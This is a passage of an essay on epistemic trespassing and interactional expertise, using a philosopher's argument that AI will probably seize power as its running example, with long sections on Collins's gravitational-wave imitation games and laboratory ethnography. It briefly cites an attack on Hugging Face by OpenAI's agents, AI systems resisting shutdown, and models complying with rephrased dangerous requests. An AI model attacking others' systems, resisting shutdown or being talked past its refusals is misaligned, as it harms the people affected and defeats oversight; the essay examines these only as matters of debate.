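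Ballantyne leaves open how far her confidence should fall. If it fell from 70% to 20%, she would no longer say that AI will probably seize power, but a 20% chance would still be alarming. The principle also applies to confidence that AI is safe. Someone who is sure that AI will never seize power, because machines have no desires, is also answering a hybridized question from one field and has the same reason to be less sure.

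### Three defences

The philosopher might reply that the other fields have nothing relevant to contribute, which is sometimes a good defence. Ballantyne rejects astrology without an astrologer's training because he has reason to think that astrologers' methods do not reliably support their claims. Machine learning is harder to dismiss, since its methods produce systems that work. She could say more modestly that her argument covers anything that pursues goals, however engineers build it, but whether training gives AI systems lasting goals is itself a question about machine learning.

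She could also say that evidence from other fields would only strengthen her case. Ballantyne thinks this is rarely true, because the evidence in debates between fields is usually mixed. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents somewhat supports her conclusion, but a training method that reliably produced systems willing to be switched off would count against it. To know that there is no evidence against her conclusion, she would have to ask people in the field or learn the field herself, and if she learned it she would no longer be trespassing.

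The philosopher could defend herself more boldly by claiming that her own evidence settles the matter. Ballantyne asks why, in that case, informed people are still arguing. The philosopher could not simply answer that her opponents have never understood the argument, because the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week exercise understood the worried participants' arguments well and still rejected them.

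This defence also confuses proving that a conclusion follows from its premises with showing that the premises are true. A philosopher may be able to do the first. But the premises here are that AI systems will have lasting goals, that they will be able to overpower people and that people will fail to stop them in time. Philosophy alone cannot show that any of these is true, and because her conclusion includes the word "probably", she must also say how likely they are.

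Ballantyne expects trespassers to defend themselves most often by saying that their skills transfer to the other field. Richard Dawkins, for instance, has suggested that philosophers of religion have no expertise that scientists like him lack. A philosopher might similarly say that a bad argument is bad in any subject, and that finding bad arguments is her profession. Even if her skills do transfer, she would still lack the other field's evidence. Psychologists would need to test whether they do, since people cannot tell by introspection how well their skills transfer.

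### Do a philosopher's skills transfer?

Ballantyne describes a 1941 experiment, in which researchers repeated one that others had done in 1908. Schoolboys in Cincinnati fired a BB gun at an underwater target. Light bends at the surface, so anyone who aimed at where the target appeared to be was almost certain to miss. The researchers explained this to some of the boys and told the others only to hit the target. When the researchers then changed the target's depth, the boys who had learned how light bends needed fewer shots to hit it.

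These boys transferred what they knew, but only to a similar situation. They were still shooting at a target under water, in the same place and only a short time later. Ballantyne cites other research in which people failed to transfer skills even to modestly different situations. Children in Brazil who did arithmetic correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. In another study, people who solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same structure.

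People also apply skills to problems that don't call for them. Researchers asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain is if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, and about three-quarters gave a number. One boy added the animals and answered 36, because that was what one did with such problems. A philosopher could make a similar mistake by applying decision theory to a computer program that is not the kind of agent the theory describes.

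In a more encouraging study, historians and high-school students tried to explain events in the Battle of Lexington from inconsistent documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other periods and places still did better than the students because they knew to ask who had written each document and why. The general habits of a discipline can therefore help in a neighbouring subject, though less than specialist knowledge does.

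Prinzing and Vazquez's *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025) provides some direct evidence on what philosophers learn. It analysed records of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, of whom 4,843 majored in philosophy. Such research is difficult because good reasoners may choose philosophy. Their earlier review, *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* (2024), found that philosophers reason better than other people on average, but found no good evidence that studying philosophy was the cause. Students in the first week of an introductory course already scored far above the general population on a test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer.

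The larger study therefore adjusted for how well students had done before college. Among students with similar scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, philosophy majors averaged 573 out of 800 on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school, and other students averaged 540. On the LSAT, the law school test, which mainly measures logical reasoning, the averages were 157 and 155 out of 180. Philosophy ranked first among 57 majors on both measures. On the mathematical part of the GRE, it ranked 30th, and philosophy majors did no better than other students overall.

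The adjustment is imperfect because the SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so philosophy majors may have been better at it from the start. The American Philosophical Association also funded the research. In an article for general readers with the same title, Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) add that their measures cannot show whether graduates use these abilities to pursue truth or for personal gain.

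A larger problem for the philosopher in the example is that a logic test contains all the information needed to answer it, while few questions about AI do. Ballantyne makes the same point about general advice such as "consider both sides", which is hard to follow without enough background knowledge to know what the other side would say. The study gives her a reason to trust her judgment about whether an argument is valid, but not about how AI systems behave. Her mathematical skills may also be no better than an average graduate's.

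Professional philosophers' judgments are also less consistent than one might expect on questions within their own field. In a trolley problem, a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone does something that kills one person instead. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral puzzles like this to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order of the cases should not affect how wrong each action is, but it changed all three groups' answers by similar amounts.

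*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015) looked for conditions that would reduce the effect of the order in which people read moral dilemmas. It surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one case, someone diverts a runaway vehicle with a switch, and in another, someone pushes a hiker into its path. When participants read about the switch first, 24% gave the two actions the same moral rating, compared with 45% when they read about the push first. Half of the participants were told to consider other versions of each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering, but this did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these puzzles were no less affected by the order than the rest.

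The wording of a question influenced philosophers too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants to choose between a safe plan and a gamble in response to a disaster. When the description said how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, but only 32% did when it presented the same outcomes as how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later research has confirmed the order effects among philosophers. In 2012, the order of the cases had also changed which general moral principles philosophers accepted afterwards, but in the larger study Schwitzgebel and Cushman could not reproduce this for the principle they had tested before.

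These experiments concern immediate judgments about short scenarios, and the argument for instrumental convergence does not depend on such judgments. The experiments are more relevant when a philosopher says how large a risk of extinction a society should accept. Her answer may depend on whether she thinks of the risk as a 10% chance that everyone dies or a 90% chance that everyone lives, and her training is unlikely to prevent this.

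Ballantyne would also want to see a record of good judgments in the new field. He says that if a classical pianist claims to play jazz, people will want to hear it. A philosopher can build such a record only on short-term questions about AI.

### What a philosopher may do instead

A philosopher who lacks the relevant expertise can acquire it. When scientists claimed to have found unconscious causes behind choices that seem free, the philosopher Alfred Mele learned enough of the science to understand what it meant for the debate about free will. Ballantyne admires this but thinks it is unusual, since most philosophers and scientists in that debate have not learned each other's subjects. A philosopher of AI would have more fields to learn than Mele did, and it is a separate question whether she could learn them by talking to practitioners without doing their work.

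She can also answer a narrower question that belongs to her own field. For example, she could say whether a wish to avoid being switched off follows from having a goal, rather than whether AI will seize power. Ballantyne warns that the narrower question may also be hybridized. Philosophers who ask only whether freedom is compatible with determinism, rather than whether people are free, still have to consider theories about the laws of nature and experiments on people's intuitions. Similarly, the philosopher of AI may need to know how neural networks work before she can say what "having a goal" means for one.

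The philosopher could also make her claim conditional, an option Ballantyne mentions only in a footnote. She could say, "If engineers are right that training will produce systems with lasting goals that nobody chose, then many of those systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off." She does not have to know whether the engineers are right, and Ballantyne counts such a statement as part of the speaker's own field.

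This works only if the step from the "if" to the "then" needs no outside knowledge. Suppose she had ended the sentence with "then those systems will seize power". That outcome would also depend on whether they could break into other computers and whether governments would respond in time, so she would need to add an "if" for each. The claim would then be easier to defend and much less alarming, which fairly reflects how much she knows. It would also be easier to misreport, because a headline writer can leave out the conditions.

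Finally, she can work with people from the other fields. Ballantyne suspects that most important questions require some trespassing, and concludes that "we should never trespass alone." If a colleague who knows machine learning checks her answer and finds nothing wrong, her belief becomes more reasonable, even though she still does not know the field. Ballantyne admits that she may not be able to tell whether her colleague's views are typical. This is a serious difficulty in AI. Researchers' estimates of the risk differ so widely that she could easily find an expert who agrees with her, but she would learn more from one who disagrees.

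The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed that people who speak outside their field should make clear that they are not giving expert testimony whenever an audience is likely to think, or could reasonably think, that they are. Under this rule, a philosophy professor who tells a television audience that human-level AI is ten years away should add that she is not an expert on how fast AI is improving. Satta (2022) quotes the rule and discusses its limits in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*.

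Satta argues that this rule is too weak for courtrooms, and that expert witnesses should make no claims outside their field that would normally require an expert. He describes the trial of Curtis Weeks, an HIV-positive prisoner in Texas who spat on a guard in 1988. Saliva does not transmit HIV, but a jury convicted Weeks of attempted murder. Two of the prosecution's three experts were a psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon, and both testified that spitting could infect someone. The surgeon admitted that she had no formal training in infectious diseases. A professor who directed a virology laboratory and ran research on HIV testified for the defence that nobody had ever shown transmission through saliva.

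The surgeon's admission came close to what Gerken asks for, but it evidently did not stop the jury from convicting. A philosopher should therefore not assume that a brief disclaimer will make her audience discount what she says, though one trial cannot show that such warnings are useless. Public debate about AI has no judge who can exclude a witness, so speakers would have to enforce Satta's stricter rule on themselves.

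### Who draws the boundaries?

Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, thinks the idea of trespassing gives too much power to established experts. He observes that the members of a field mostly decide who counts as an expert in it. This often works well, but a group can occupy a subject without having the knowledge it claims, which Smith calls epistemic squatting. His examples include string theorists, who in his view promised for decades that their theory would become testable. One of their most persistent critics was a mathematician, Peter Woit.

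AI researchers could be squatters in this sense if they treated extinction as their own subject merely because they build AI systems. Specialists in existential risk could be too, if they mainly cited and promoted one another.

Smith also thinks Ballantyne neglects the benefits of outsiders. In one study Smith cites, roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make workers more willing to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group had more original ideas for the other groups' fields than for its own. Ballantyne can accept this, because he allows outsiders to investigate and make suggestions. Smith's example of the writer Zeynep Tufekci is more difficult for Ballantyne. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, she argued publicly for masks, against health authorities' advice, and Smith says the authorities later admitted she was right. Ballantyne could answer that she had learned the relevant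 evidence and so was not trespassing. But an onlooker would have had to examine that evidence to know this, and until then the accusation of trespassing would not have helped. Smith acknowledges that many other outsiders spread dangerous nonsense about the virus.

He also complains that Ballantyne supports his doubts about transfer with a single experiment. The complaint is unfair, because the published article describes several, but none of them tests whether skill in philosophy carries over to machine learning.

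Another reply is that many fields overlap, so crossing from one to another need not be suspicious. Suppose a cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant, and the blood specialist in charge of the patient rejects the advice because the patient is too poorly nourished for the treatment. The blood specialist does not claim to know more about cancer, but shares the other doctor's medical training and knows more about the patient's overall condition. On this view, a person's authority in a neighbouring field extends as far as the overlap. A hospital lawyer who helps write the policy on brain death can speak about its legal definition, but not about ventilator settings.

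Philosophy overlaps with AI research in logic, probability and decision theory. If an engineer argues that a system will be harmless because its goal is harmless, a philosopher can point out the mistake without asking permission, and the engineer should take her seriously. The overlap does not extend to predicting how soon a company will be able to build such a system. Ballantyne could agree with most of this. He and his critics mainly disagree about who has to justify themselves. He expects people who judge outside their own field to defend doing so, while his critics would often presume that they have something to contribute.

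### Builders trespass too

Ballantyne's best-known examples of trespassers are scientists. Besides Pauling and Dawkins, he names the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who has called philosophy useless but, in Ballantyne's view, doesn't know much about it. Success in one field may even make the problem worse. Ballantyne recalls that Socrates found the skilled craftsmen of Athens overconfident about everything else because they were so good at their crafts.

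An AI researcher who predicts that rival companies will never agree to slow down is making a claim about politics and economics. One who predicts that an AI system will cause a pandemic needs to know virology and public health, as Gary Marcus pointed out. An engineer who dismisses the danger because governments would step in is also judging outside their own field.

Builders can use the same three defences when they judge outside their field, and they face the same problems. A researcher may say that politics is irrelevant because a superintelligent system would outwit any government, but governments might act before anyone builds one. He may say that he has seen the AI race from inside, but he learns little from that about which agreements the United States and China would sign. Or he may trust his skill with data, but if he extends a trend in test scores to predict the death toll of an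 epidemic, he may be treating two different kinds of quantity as if they were comparable.

Someone judging outside his field may also fail to notice how little he knows. Ballantyne cites research by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who found that people who know little about a subject are bad at recognising this, because they lack the knowledge they would need to spot their own mistakes. A builder who has never studied epidemics would struggle to see what is missing from his forecast of one.

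He too could avoid this fault by studying virology, working with a virologist or limiting his claims to what the models can do. He could also say that if virologists are right that getting written instructions is the main obstacle to making a dangerous pathogen, the next generation of models will remove it. A virologist could then tell him whether getting instructions is the main obstacle or the laboratory work is harder.

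## How much of a field can a theorist learn without practising it?

A philosopher who tried to learn about AI by talking to engineers, without ever training a model, would be following the example of Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years travelling to most of their conferences. He never built apparatus, did calculations or helped write a physics paper. But in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) recalls that by the late 1990s he could discuss the physicists' work with them fluently and in technical terms.

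### Talking and doing

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call the ability to do a field's work contributory expertise. A physicist who designs mirrors for a gravitational-wave detector has it, and so does an engineer who trains language models. Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's technical talk, gained through long contact with the people who do the work. Practitioners have it too, because they need it to learn their craft, but a person can have it without being able to do the work.

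Understanding a field takes years because much of what specialists know is tacit, meaning they cannot fully put it into words. A newcomer absorbs it by joining in their conversations, much as people pick up a native language. Reading the journals is a poor substitute. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, claim that someone who has had enough of these conversations can understand a practice well enough to make technical judgments as well as practitioners do. They do not claim that anyone can learn to carry out the practice this way.

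Their main argument is that specialists already depend on this kind of understanding. In a large physics project, each person learns one or two jobs and coordinates by talking with people who do dozens of others. An outsider who has learned only the talk is therefore not much worse off than a newcomer who has learned one job. Collins also observed meetings at the US National Science Foundation where committees made technical decisions without running experiments or doing calculations. At most, they discussed results that others had produced.

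An argument Collins had in 2000 shows the level he had in mind. Barry Barish directed LIGO, an American project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, thought the team should first do more research on a 40-metre prototype, in case unknown sources of noise spoiled the larger machines. Barish told Collins that the prototype was already quiet enough and that arms a hundred times longer would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins, arguing Spero's case, asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need to have enough light. It had not. Barish agreed that power recycling could bring new noise, but only of a kind he considered boring rather than fundamental.

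In his notes on the conversation, Collins challenged readers to work out his next question before he revealed it. He wrote that anyone who couldn't had less interactional expertise than he did, even if they had fully understood his explanation of the physics. A philosopher who has read several clear books about AI could try the same exercise with an engineer's arguments.

### The imitation game

People are poor judges of their own fluency, so Collins and Evans devised a test based on the imitation game, the parlour game that also inspired Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. In the original game, a man pretends to be a woman, or a woman pretends to be a man, while a judge asks written questions. In Collins and Evans's version, the judge belongs to a particular group and questions both another member and an outsider who pretends to belong. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the outsider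 has probably learned how the group talks.

Colour-blind people grow up among people who constantly talk about colour, so they have every opportunity to learn how others discuss it without sharing their experience of it. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, tested whether colour-blind people could pass as having normal colour vision, and whether people with normal colour vision could pass as colour-blind. The researchers also ran the same test with perfect pitch, the ability to identify a musical note by ear. People with perfect pitch live among people who lack it, while most other people rarely hear anyone discuss what having it is like.

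In the two experiments, judges could not distinguish real members of a group from imitators who had spent their lives among them, but they could pick out imitators who had not. Colour-blind players passed as people with normal colour vision, while players without perfect pitch failed to pass as people who had it. The most likely explanation is that the colour-blind players had heard far more conversation among the people they were imitating.

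A later experiment with blind people produced a larger contrast. Blind players passed as sighted in 86% of cases, while sighted players passed as blind in 13%. In one exchange, a judge asked how accurately a person could see whether a tennis ball had touched the line. The blind player replied that a line judge could not tell a ball on the line from one a millimetre outside it. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, say they expected this experiment to show where fluency would break down, and were surprised when it did not. The blind players had lost their sight in early childhood, so they may have kept some visual memories, though the judges asked only about adult life.

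Research on people blind from birth avoids that problem. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study by Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, with 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. The blind participants had developed a rich understanding of colour through language alone.

These participants, however, had heard people talk about colour and sight all their lives, and no philosopher will hear that much about machine learning. The tests that Collins took in physics are closer to a philosopher's situation.

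### Passing as a physicist

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) describes two such tests. In one, which *Nature* reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist asked Collins and another physicist in the field seven technical questions. Nine more physicists then compared the seven pairs of answers, knowing that one answer in each pair was from Collins. Seven said they could not tell who was who, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

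The rules helped Collins. The questions involved no mathematics and nothing personal, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and the organisers edited out obvious signs of style. The judges also had only one physicist to compare him with, so he would have looked good if that physicist had answered carelessly. But he was not reciting memorised answers. In Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, he says that some of the questions were new to him and gave him a fright, but that he found he could work out the answers.

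By 2015 Collins was attending only about one meeting a year and suspected that his knowledge had faded. He took a more elaborate test with eight new questions. One asked how a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies would change if its laser were ten times more powerful. Three gravitational-wave physicists also answered, as did three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. The markers received all 72 answers in random order and gave each one between 1 and 4 points, so totals could range from 8 to 32. These were the average totals:

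| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two informed social scientists | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as their own colleagues. With so few people involved, the two-point difference could easily be chance. The six-point difference between Collins and the astronomers is less likely to be chance, although only three astronomers took part.

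These astronomers and astrophysicists had the right general training and worked near the specialists, yet they scored only two points more than the social scientists. The best of them said he had relied on seminars, popular articles and papers he had read as a member of review and policy committees. Collins says that peer review depends on interactional expertise, but if this astronomer is typical, some reviewers have rather little of it. And if AI is like physics in this respect, a degree in computer science is weak evidence that someone understands how engineers train large language models.

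Social scientists who didn't know the field gave all four groups between 17 and 20 points. Collins concludes that the public is very easy to fool because all experts look the same to it. Two markers are too few to establish that, but physicists from other specialties also had trouble telling the groups apart. Collins later asked two of them from another university to mark the answers. One gave every group between 17 and 19. The other gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. This was the only marker who clearly separated Collins from the specialists, and he suspects that differences in style were the reason.

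Collins found his own worst mistake when he marked the others' answers. One question asked what noise a detector would avoid by being underground, and he thought the physicists had answered it wrongly. He believed the main benefit was escaping the small changes in gravity that occur when wind alters the density of the air, and that a shallow tunnel would be enough for that. Physicists had believed this ten years earlier, but they had since found that the effect of the air was small. Tiny ripples in the earth's surface mattered more, and only a much deeper tunnel would reduce their effect. Collins had missed the change because he was no longer part of the conversations where he would have heard about it.

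Opinion in AI changes faster. Even the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated how far AI systems would advance by 2025. A philosopher who learned the field well in 2022 and then stopped talking to researchers would soon have been as wrong, and perhaps as confident, as Collins was.

Collins could correct a technical error like this with a short conversation. He found it much harder to keep track of whom to take seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had claimed years earlier to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper that linked his detections to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looked like work that could win a Nobel Prize. When Collins asked physicists about it, he found that only he had read it. Weber's reputation was so poor by then that they ignored the paper. Nearly twenty years later, the software that screens submissions to a major physics archive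 still found nothing unusual about it.

Nothing in Weber's paper shows that physicists dismissed it without reading it, so a philosopher could study it for weeks and not find out. Dismissing it unread may have been unfair to Weber, but anyone who cited the paper as evidence would need to know that physicists had dismissed it, and why.

When the first gravitational-wave signal arrived in September 2015, Collins saved 104 emails that physicists sent during the first two days. They came from 45 people, and he knew only about 20 of them. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He often couldn't tell how much weight to give the opinions of people he didn't know, and he says it takes years to learn the strengths and biases of a community like this one.

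A Cardiff physicist wrote the questions for the 2015 test, but Collins organised it, had a theory to defend and was its main subject. He reported his errors frankly. Still, the result would be more convincing if someone else had repeated it with several outsiders in several fields.

### Is fluency enough?

The ban on mathematics bothered the reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, who pointed out that one mathematical problem would have exposed Collins. Collins and Evans had argued that physicists do not use mathematics in meetings or when judging proposals, and that many hardly need it. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work.

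The reviewer would also rather have a technical paper checked by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who could pass as a specialist. The astronomers' low marks in 2015 count somewhat against this, but nobody in that test had to find a mistake in a calculation. People are unlikely to learn how to check calculations through conversation alone. A philosopher who had learned about AI only by talking might understand why researchers distrust a safety test but be unable to check the statistics behind it.

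Collins does not think that his fluency entitles him to decide scientific questions. After his argument with Barish, he wrote that nothing depended on his own opinion about noise, whereas Barish had to act on his and take responsibility for it. This reason is based on their roles, so it would hold even if Collins understood the noise as well as Barish did. A later episode, however, suggests a limit to what Collins understood. He tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself and ended up in a heated dispute with the physicists. Collins and Evans now call this attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

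Collins and Evans make a possible exception that is relevant to existential risk. Collins imagined that gravitational waves caused cancer in people living near power lines. Physicists who had dismissed a doubtful detection would have no new reason to believe in it, but the remaining uncertainty would matter much more because lives would depend on it. A fluent outsider could reasonably press them to tell policymakers how unsure they were. A philosopher might do the same when AI researchers set aside an unlikely danger to get on with their work. Collins and Evans insist that she would need real fluency to do this, and that concern for the public is no substitute.

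Another objection is that Collins learned from more than talk, since he visited the detectors. Rodrigo Ribeiro, who helped run the 2006 experiments and wrote his doctorate under Collins and Evans, made this case with his colleague Lima. They distinguish between people who only hear about a practice, people who also watch it, and people who carry it out, and they think these kinds of contact lead to different levels of understanding. They say there is no example of anyone becoming fluent through talk alone. Some of their evidence comes from trainees who found it helpful to visit their future workplace.

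Collins and Evans reply that seeing a practice can help without being necessary. The blind players could discuss line calls even though they could not watch tennis. Visitors to a gravitational-wave detector see concrete covers, steel tubes and screens they cannot interpret, and learn nothing from these about how it works. Collins and Evans also describe Collins's visit to a detector in Tokyo with unexplained noise, which many people blamed on stray light reflecting off the inside of a tube. His host told him that this was wrong, because knocking or shaking the tube did not affect the output. Collins later used this argument to change the mind of Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager. Collins cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself, and Sanders certainly had not.

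The story shows that a description can replace a demonstration, at least for someone like Sanders, who managed a project that built similar instruments. It is weaker evidence about a listener without that background. Collins and Evans admit that it is very hard to test their boldest claim, that someone with complete fluency would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that a successful player had learned everything from talk, and few people learn a practice that way.

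The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger raised a more general doubt, since they held that understanding depends on having a body. Much of the debate concerned Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind and severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Dreyfus and Selinger pointed out that she still had a body with a front and a back. Collins answered that if such a minimal body is enough, people can learn nearly everything practical from conversation. In his view, nobody could talk about tennis unless some people played it, but any one person can learn to talk about it without playing. Collins and Evans concede that Sacks's account is not reliable evidence, because he wrote it for a different purpose.

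This matters less for a philosopher of AI, who has an ordinary body and has used computers for years. She has more reason to worry about Ribeiro and Lima's objection, but she could partly answer it by training a small model herself. Collins and Evans say that a researcher who has the chance to join in the work would be a fool to refuse it.

### Degrees and joint papers

A philosopher could also take a degree in the science. Collins and Evans warn that classroom students learn the science their teachers present, which is far from what researchers are currently arguing about. Doctoral students come much closer, because they join a research community and absorb its tacit knowledge. They also learn skills they could not pick up from conversation, such as running an experiment or checking a proof. But a doctorate covers one specialty, and the astronomers in the 2015 test show how little may carry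 over to another. The knowledge also goes out of date unless its holder stays in touch with the field.

Some philosophers publish in science journals. Pradeu, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *Philosophy in Science*, looked at the 100 philosophers of science most cited in philosophy of science journals, after excluding professional scientists. Between 1977 and 2017, 78 of them published at least one paper in a science journal, 58 published at least two and 29 at least five. On average, the 100 published about four papers in science journals and between 14 and 15 in philosophy of science journals.

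The researchers also identified 101 philosophers who had published five or more papers in science journals, most of whom were not among the 100 most cited. Of these, 56 had published at least as much in science journals as in philosophy of science. Their science papers received a little under two-thirds as many citations as the average paper in the same field and year. The figure was 84% in biology, 49% in computer science and 41% in physics.

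Since scientists often cite papers without using them much, Pradeu and colleagues also looked for papers that had clearly helped scientists. In 1977 David Malament proved a theorem about how far the pattern of causes and effects determines the structure of space and time, and physicists still use it in work on quantum gravity. David Hull introduced new terms into a dispute about what natural selection acts on, and showed that biologists had been arguing partly because they used the same words for different things. Biologists later elected him president of the Society for Systematic Biology.

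Philosophers made other contributions by working with scientists. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson proposed a definition of a superorganism, a group of animals on which natural selection acts much as it does on a single animal. Biologists then tested whether particular species met the definition. A joint paper is weaker evidence of what the philosopher knows, because the scientist may have supplied all the science. But working with a scientist follows Ballantyne's advice never to trespass alone.

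These philosophers were probably unusual from the start, since philosophers of science tend to know more science than the ethicists and decision theorists who write about extinction. The period studied also ended before the current generation of language models. Pradeu and Lemoine are philosophers based in a biology laboratory, so they were counting people like themselves. In a conference abstract, also called *Philosophy in Science*, they describe a double "impostor syndrome", in which philosophers find such work not entirely philosophical and scientists find it not entirely scientific.

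### Testing a philosopher of AI risk

Researchers disagree about how much fluency a person needs before it counts as expertise. In CoLab's *Interactional Expertise*, a group that studies collaboration between disciplines hopes the idea will bring recognition to many people whom others would not see as experts. Collins and Evans prefer a stricter standard, and would reject any that counted as experts the parents who believed the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents cared deeply and had strong views about the science, but they had not spent time among vaccine researchers. Collins and Evans therefore propose asking whether a person could pass an imitation game, how long she has spent talking with the field's leading researchers, and whether she knows which publications those researchers do not find credible.

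To test a philosopher of AI risk, someone who trains language models could write eight questions, such as why a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests sometimes complies when a user rephrases them. The philosopher would answer them, along with several researchers who also train language models, some computer scientists from other specialties and some well-informed people with no technical training. Other researchers would mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The philosopher would need to answer under supervision, because she could otherwise use a language model to write her answers.

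The choice of judge would matter too. Ribeiro and Lima pointed out that colour-blind judges can catch pretenders by a common mistake, which is to assume that colour-blind people read traffic lights only by the position of the lamps. Collins and Evans agree that a judge's skill affects the result. The person who writes the questions should therefore know what philosophers usually get wrong about machine learning, or the test will be too easy.

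In a second part, she could read a dozen technical papers and say which ones specialists ignore. The papers should not be about extinction, because researchers disagree so much about the risk that her answers might only show which side she had been talking to. She may also struggle to get the practice she needs. Collins could go to most of the conferences in his field, but many of the people who train the largest models work inside companies, where she could join their conversations only as an employee or a guest.

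If she passed, she would have the kind of knowledge Wilks found missing in Bostrom's work. Her estimate of the chance of extinction could still be wrong, and she would need separate tests for computer security and virology.

Collins, Evans and others have run imitation games about colour vision, pitch, blindness, religion, sexuality, chronic illness and gravitational waves. None of these was about AI risk, though someone else may have run one that was. As a second-best option, Collins and Evans suggest an imaginary game, where a person asks herself which questions she would fail and whether those failures would undermine her claims. A philosopher could do this before she publishes, preferably with an engineer choosing the questions.

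## What does a philosopher gain by doing fieldwork among engineers and scientists?

Harry Collins spent time among physicists to study how they decide what to believe, and he became fluent in their technical talk largely as a by-product. Some philosophers now do similar fieldwork for their own purposes. They usually acquire interactional expertise too, but they also see what scientists leave out of their papers, such as abandoned attempts, shortcuts and the reasons for them. Arguments about dangerous technologies often assume things about how engineers work, and a philosopher who has watched engineers can check some of these assumptions.

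### From ordinary language to the laboratory

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin used the phrase "field work in philosophy" in his 1956 lecture *A Plea for Excuses* to describe studying how English is used. He thought philosophers could learn about responsibility by looking at how people excuse themselves, for instance when they would say they did something by mistake and when by accident. He recommended dictionaries and law reports as sources, so this fieldwork could be done in a library.

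In the 1970s a few researchers began to observe scientists at work. Bruno Latour spent about two years at the Salk Institute, a biological research centre in California. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), he and the sociologist Steve Woolgar described how its scientists turned instrument readings into accepted facts. Many philosophers distrusted this kind of study. In *Rethinking Ethnography for Philosophy of Science* (2022), Nersessian and MacLeod trace the distrust to relativism. Latour, Woolgar and others explained scientists' beliefs by social and cultural causes, including personal interests, and played down or denied the role of reasoning.

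Nersessian and MacLeod reply that the method does not require this theory. An observer can record both how a scientist reasons and whom she wants to impress. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins had already studied how the crews of ships and planes solve problems together, and Nersessian and MacLeod adapt his approach to laboratories.

Philosophers of science were meanwhile becoming more interested in what scientists do day to day, which historical records often don't preserve. Michael Faraday left detailed notebooks, diaries and letters, but few scientists now do. When Nersessian's team asked the director of a tissue-engineering laboratory for its notebooks, he replied, "what notebooks?" The laboratory kept only experimental data, stored in computer files.

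### How to study a laboratory

Ethnography is the close study of people where they live or work. Nersessian's team studied two laboratories in biomedical engineering and two in systems biology, where researchers build computer models of living systems. The team knew neither field beforehand. They first interviewed each director and toured each laboratory, then collected data intensively for at least a year. They took notes while people worked, recorded interviews and meetings, photographed whiteboards, and gathered grant proposals, emails and drafts of papers. They would not count interviews alone as ethnography, because the observer needs several kinds of evidence to check against one another.

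The team then coded the material by attaching a descriptive label to each passage of an interview or field note. If an engineer said she hoped her device would predict what happens in a living artery, a coder might label the passage "model used for prediction". Pairs of coders went through the first transcripts line by line, the whole group debated the labels, and the team showed early interpretations to the scientists. An outside auditor checked the procedures and how closely the coders agreed. After coding about a fifth of the interviews this way, the team coded the rest more selectively. It grouped the labels into broader categories and looked for patterns that held in more than one laboratory.

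These precautions matter because a philosopher who arrives with a favourite theory may find it everywhere. Nersessian and MacLeod began with open questions, such as how researchers justify a new method. But they still chose the questions, and the team studied only four laboratories, found partly by luck, which cannot represent all of science. They recommend moving back and forth between cases and theory, and testing each general claim on further cases before relying on it.

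Knowing how scientists work does not establish how they ought to work. If most researchers skipped a safety check, the check could still be necessary. Nersessian and MacLeod claim only that philosophers can judge a scientific method better when they know how scientists use it, what scientists want from it and what limits they work under. A philosopher who observes scientists may find that a philosophical standard requires data nobody can get, or that the scientists have a different goal from the one the standard assumes.

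### A model that looked like a mechanism

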